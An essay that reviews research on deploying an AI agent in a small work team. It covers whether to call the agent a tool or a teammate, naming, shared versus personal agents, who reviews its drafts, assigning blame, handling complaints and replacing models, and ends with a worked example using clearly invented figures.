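The evidence that witnesses would be distressed comes from experiments with robots such as Cozmo, which could look sad. An agent in a chat has no face and may answer an insult with a polite apology, so its colleagues might feel less sympathy for it, or none. They could still think worse of the person who insulted it. To test this, a confederate could insult the agent in some team chats and politely correct it in others. The other members would then rate how much they trusted the confederate and wanted to work together again.

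## Choices in deploying an AI agent in a small team

A team that adopts an AI agent has to decide, among other things, what to call it, who checks its work and what happens when a new version replaces it. The evidence on these choices comes mostly from short experiments, imagined scenarios and teams with robots. A team should therefore treat its first decisions as provisional and keep enough records to tell when to change them.

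### Tool or teammate

In 2007 Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued that robots, "lacking humanlike mental models and a sense of self", might prove untrustworthy and that human teams would reject them. A mental model here is an understanding of the task and of what teammates know and intend. *Sharing a work team with robots* quotes this passage and also cites Joanna Bryson and Philip Kime's opposite worry that people too readily treat machines as moral agents because of superficial similarities such as language.

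*Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a discussion among human factors researchers, gives a common reply to the first argument: search-and-rescue teams work with dogs, which also lack human cognitive abilities. The dispute continues in *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a set of essays by Naikar, Hoffman and colleagues.

Whether an AI agent counts as a teammate depends on what a teammate has to be able to do. If a teammate must understand its colleagues' intentions, Team Agent fell short when it treated ordinary differences of opinion as conflicts. If a teammate only has to do a dependable share of the work, a dog qualifies and a good agent might too. Groom and Nass's prediction that people would reject robots as teammates has held up only in part, since Baxter's operators called the robot a work partner although it understood nothing about them. But people can accept a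 machine that does not deserve their trust, which is the danger that concerned Bryson and Kime.

A team can leave that question open and ask how the word "teammate" affects people's behaviour. Many companies already use such language. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) cites a survey in which 76% of executives viewed AI agents more as coworkers than as tools. The article supports the comparison but warns that a fast, confident agent may lead people to relax their judgment.

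Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, ran an experiment with 813 managers in finance and human resources. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had drafted them, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had. All three groups received the same documents.

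Across all the managers, reading "AI employee" instead of "AI tool" made no significant difference to any main outcome. It did make a difference among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on organisational or workflow charts, which 23% of managers in the preliminary survey had reported. The table shows how results changed with the "AI employee" description.

| Measure | Average for "AI tool", companies that list agents | Change for "AI employee", same companies | Change for "AI employee", other companies |
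|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the review (0 to 1) | 0.44 | −0.069 | +0.015 |
| Managers who asked for another review | 50% | +22.1 points | −3.1 points |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | −9.3 points | +0.5 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 19% | +8.4 points | +1.7 points |

If 23% of the managers in the experiment also came from companies that list agents, each condition had only about 60 of them. Companies also weren't randomly assigned to list agents. Those that do tend to be large firms, often in technology or finance, and may differ in other ways that affect how managers review. Wiles and colleagues checked company size, industry and managers' use of AI, and none of these produced the same pattern.

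The descriptions differed in length of service as well as label. Managers in the tool condition read that they had recently started using the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Managers might check a system less closely after six months, whatever it is called. The human Alex had been there just as long without a similar drop in accuracy, but people may judge a machine's record differently.

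The extra requests for review are not clear evidence that managers were avoiding responsibility, because managers who had reviewed badly had a good reason to ask. Wiles and colleagues rewarded managers for asking if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and penalised them for asking if they had caught most.

Some accounts of the experiment leave out how limited the effect was. The published summary in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors, as though this applied to managers in general. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* states that managers review less carefully as soon as they think of an AI as a coworker.

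Evidence is mixed on whether calling an agent a "teammate" makes people more willing to use it. In *What's in a Name?* (2026), 505 students imagined a new AI technology joining their team. Those who read "teammate" instead of "tool" thought it was more able to plan and to feel, and people who thought it could plan and act for itself tended to find it more useful. Apart from that benefit, which was worth about 0.1 points, the word lowered ratings of usefulness, ease and willingness to work with the AI by 0.27 to 0.42 points. In Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?* (2026), the psychologist Alexandra Harris-Watson suggests this may be because staff feel their organisation is devaluing them.

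There is little evidence that calling an AI agent a teammate brings colleagues closer. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) analysed 150 people who imagined a day's work with an AI system. Describing the system as a teammate did not significantly change how they saw it. Participants who did see it as a teammate reported much more team cohesion (a correlation of 0.80). But the cohesion questionnaire included "I have a good relationship with the AI", and the teammate questionnaire included "The AI and I together form a social unit". Someone who agrees with one statement will probably agree with the other, and neither concerns how colleagues feel about each other.

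A team could also try to make an agent feel more like a teammate by letting it act more independently. In *Is it me or is it us* (Müller, Graf and colleagues, 2025), 94 people each experienced an agent with no, partial and high autonomy. Partial autonomy gave people a stronger sense of being a team than no autonomy did, but high autonomy added nothing. The paper's highlights describe an inverted U, which would mean that the feeling declined again at high autonomy. However, partial and high autonomy did not differ, so the reported results fit a levelling-off better. A team should therefore decide how much an agent may do without approval based on the risks of the task, not to make it feel more like a colleague.

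A plain description such as "drafting agent" is safer for most teams. The evidence that calling an agent an "employee" weakens checking comes from one subgroup, but the evidence that calling it a "teammate" improves relations between colleagues is even weaker. A modest description may also prevent disappointment. *AI-teaming*, a review by Schmutz, Outland and colleagues, reports that trust in AI teammates tends to decline because people overestimate them at first.

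### Name and personality

A team can give its agent a functional name, such as "invoice agent", or a human name and a personality. People need some name to address the agent in a group chat, but a functional name works as well as a human one.

People may enjoy working with an agent that has a personality, as some did with Snackbot and GPT-4o, but a pleasant manner is not evidence of accuracy. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on AI that supports decisions and describes a "fluency trap", in which AI often gains people's trust without improving their decisions.

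The experiment by Wiles and colleagues cannot isolate the effect of a name, because ALEX-3 also had a manager and a place on the organisational chart. A company could test this by giving some teams an agent with a human name and others the same agent with a functional name, then planting errors in its drafts to see which teams catch more.

Until such a test exists, a functional name and a plain manner are a sensible default, though the evidence for them is weak. The matplotlib case suggests that the agent's written instructions probably matter more than its name, so everyone on the team should be able to read them.

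### One shared agent or one each

A shared agent lets everyone see the same requests and answers, while a separate agent for each person allows private questions and personal settings. In Chow and colleagues' scenarios, people were more willing to ask colleagues for help when the AI conversation was visible, which favours a shared agent. But a shared agent may also lead to unwanted notifications and neglected requests, as Team Agent did, or to jealousy, as Snackbot did.

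Giving each person a separate agent avoids some of these problems but could draw teammates away from each other. In the subgroup experiment by You and Robert, each person had their own robot, so the experiment cannot show whether sharing one would have kept teammates closer.

A survey by You and Robert also asked 112 people about keeping good relations between colleagues who work with robots. The University of Michigan press release *It's complicated* (2022) says the respondents managed people who worked directly with robots in manufacturing, sales, hospitals, financial advising and other fields, but the journal abstract describes them as managers and employees who worked with robots themselves.

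The respondents recommended training, leadership and better communication between people. They also mentioned picnics, sports events and shared breaks. According to the press release, such measures "mitigated" the effects of subgroups, but this is based on the respondents' opinions. Nobody compared teams that took breaks together with similar teams that did not, and colleagues who already like each other are more likely to go on picnics together.

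Shared breaks are still worth trying because they are easy to arrange and replace some of the contact that colleagues lose when they ask an agent instead of each other. A team could reasonably start with one shared agent for common work and allow private use for rough drafts and sensitive questions. People would then post in the shared chat anything that affects a colleague.

### Checking and repairing its work

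In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, even managers who thought they were reviewing a tool's work averaged only 0.48 out of 1 for accuracy. They were short of time, but the result suggests that review by one hurried person is a poor safeguard, whatever a team calls its agent.

The agent's draft could be read by the person who assigned the task, one fixed reviewer, or each team member in turn. The person who assigned the task is a practical first reader because they know what they wanted and, unlike someone who sends AI-written code to an open-source maintainer, have to do some of the extra work a careless request creates. But people may overlook mistakes in their own instructions, so important work needs a second reader.

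Taking turns as reviewer spreads the work, but it can become unclear who is responsible between turns. A fixed reviewer makes responsibility clear but may become overloaded, just as hospital robots could need help when staff were already busy. A simulation by Kotalwar and colleagues somewhat supports naming a person who must approve certain actions, but it had no human participants.

Wiles and colleagues recommend giving each agent a person who is ultimately responsible for its work. They also recommend review standards that stop people from asking for another review instead of reading carefully. Both ideas are sensible, but the experiment tested neither.

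An agent may keep making a mistake that people have corrected in its drafts. Five people might each fix the same wrong date format without the person responsible for the agent ever hearing about it. Reviewers should record recurring faults, and the team should set aside time for someone to change the agent's instructions or file access.

### Credit and blame

Once an agent has a name, people can blame it as they would a colleague. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* describes a manager who told Wiles and colleagues that when their company's agent, Kevin, got something wrong, people would ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" That question could help if it led someone to inspect Kevin's instructions. But a company cannot discipline Kevin, and people may overlook the person who approved the work.

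A team can keep a record of who requested each piece of work, what the agent did and who approved it. If there was an error, the record should also include the cause, such as an outdated file, an unclear request or a skipped check. For example, a note that the agent used last year's prices because nobody had replaced the file shows the team what to fix.

Responsibility should not fall automatically on the last person to approve the work. If a manager gives someone 20 minutes to check five long documents, the manager has contributed to the errors that person misses. People who expect to take all the blame may also stop reporting errors.

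Credit is harder to assign on the available evidence, because Wiles and colleagues asked managers whom they held accountable for the documents, but not who deserved praise for good ones. A record of requests, drafts and corrections would at least show the work of someone who regularly repairs drafts that a colleague presents.

### Conduct and complaints

A team could let members decide for themselves how to treat the agent, forbid insulting it, or write a broader rule about how people behave in shared spaces. The broader rule is the easiest to justify because it concerns colleagues rather than the agent's welfare.

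The rule should leave people free to criticise the work bluntly. A comment like "The second paragraph is wrong again" is useful because it identifies what to fix, unlike a string of insults. The team also needs an open way to refuse the agent's help, like the tag that kept Team Agent from reading a message. People who can openly keep a document private have less reason to secretly sabotage the agent with bad instructions.

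Complaints about the agent could go to its supplier, the company's technical staff, the team's manager or a chosen team member. Whoever receives them needs permission to turn off notifications, restrict the agent's access or suspend it. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* (2026) argues that companies have found it easy to name someone responsible for AI, but that the name "does less than you might think". This is a trade-publication opinion piece, but the TUG case supports the general point, because findings about staff complaints reached a manufacturer that could change the robot.

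The person who chose the agent should not be the only one handling complaints about it, because they may take criticism personally. In a team of five, a complaint is rarely anonymous, so people also need someone outside the team to complain to. That person should explain what will change or why nothing will, because otherwise people may stop raising complaints.

### Changing or withdrawing the agent

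A company can replace an agent's model without notice, announce the change in advance, or run both versions side by side for a while. The GPT-4o protests suggest that sudden withdrawal can upset people. No study of those protests compared similar groups with and without notice, so nobody knows how much a warning helps.

In *People work better with robots when they see them as teammates*, the researcher You warned that teams could feel a sense of loss when a robot is gone, and that too much attachment to it might reduce their performance with other robots. This is expert opinion that the bottle-race experiments didn't test, since no one's robot was replaced in them.

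The announcement of a new version should cover the date, the reason and what will change, including whether the agent keeps its memory and who can still read the old conversations. People also need time to save work and try the new version on familiar tasks. Running both versions for a while costs more, but it lets people check whether a complaint about the new version reflects worse work or only a different style.

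When a team replaces an agent's model, keeping the agent's old name may ease the change for someone attached to it. But the old name may also lead reviewers to look for mistakes where the old model made them, and to trust the new model because of the old one's record. Adding a version number to the name and checking more drafts than usual for the first few weeks would reduce this risk.

### An example with five people

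Suppose five people who write reports for clients adopt a shared drafting agent. For three months before and three months after, they count the reports in which someone later finds an error, the reports sent without the agreed check, and the complaints about their software. Each person also rates how close they feel to each of the four others, from 1 to 7, before and after, which gives 20 ratings each time. They rate their closeness to the agent after a trial week, before using it for real reports, and again at the end.

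The team produces 200 reports in the first period and 300 in the second. The table shows five possible outcomes, with invented figures.

| Result | Closeness to colleagues | Closeness to agent | Reports with errors | Unchecked reports | Complaints | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5.0 | 2.5 | 10 (5%) | 4 (2%) | 3 | |
| A | 5.0 | 5.2 | 12 (4%) | 6 (2%) | 4 | No change |
| B | 5.0 | 5.2 | 24 (8%) | 45 (15%) | 2 | Restore the checks |
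| C | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12 (4%) | 6 (2%) | 14, ten from one person | Share out the corrections |
| D | 4.2 | 2.5 | 12 (4%) | 6 (2%) | 4 | Ambiguous |
| E | 5.0 | 4.0 | 6 (2%) | 45 (15%) | 0 | Ambiguous |

In A, people have grown fond of the agent, and the team would count as divided on the subgroup score, but there is no sign of harm. The team wrote 100 more reports and had two more faulty ones, so the error rate fell.

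In B, the team should act because more reports are going unchecked. The increase in errors could be chance, since a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five even if the true error rate had stayed the same. The increase in unchecked reports is far too large to be chance. The cause may be workload rather than fondness for the agent, because the team also has 50% more reports to check. If people are skipping checks for lack of time, the team needs fewer reports or more reviewers, and giving the agent a duller personality would not help.

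In C, ten complaints come from one person. If the complaints are about correcting the agent's drafts, that person is probably doing most of this work, and the team should divide it differently. The low error rate may depend on this person's unnoticed effort.

D is ambiguous because an average can fall in different ways. All 20 ratings may have dropped by 0.8 points, perhaps because people now ask the agent questions they used to ask each other, or because everyone has been busy. Or one person may have fallen out with the other four. If the eight ratings between them each dropped by two points, the average would fall by the same amount. The individual ratings would show which had happened, but not whether the agent had caused it.

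In E, the agent may have become so reliable that the check wastes time, or clients may not have noticed its errors yet. The team could go back and check all 45 reports. Even if it found no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, so the team should check more reports before dropping the rule. A lack of complaints could mean that people are satisfied or that they have given up complaining.

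Someone outside the team should collect the ratings, because in a team of five, people can easily guess who gave a low one, so members may be polite instead of honest. A similar team that adopts the agent three months later would be a useful comparison. If closeness falls just as much in the waiting team, the agent is probably not the cause.
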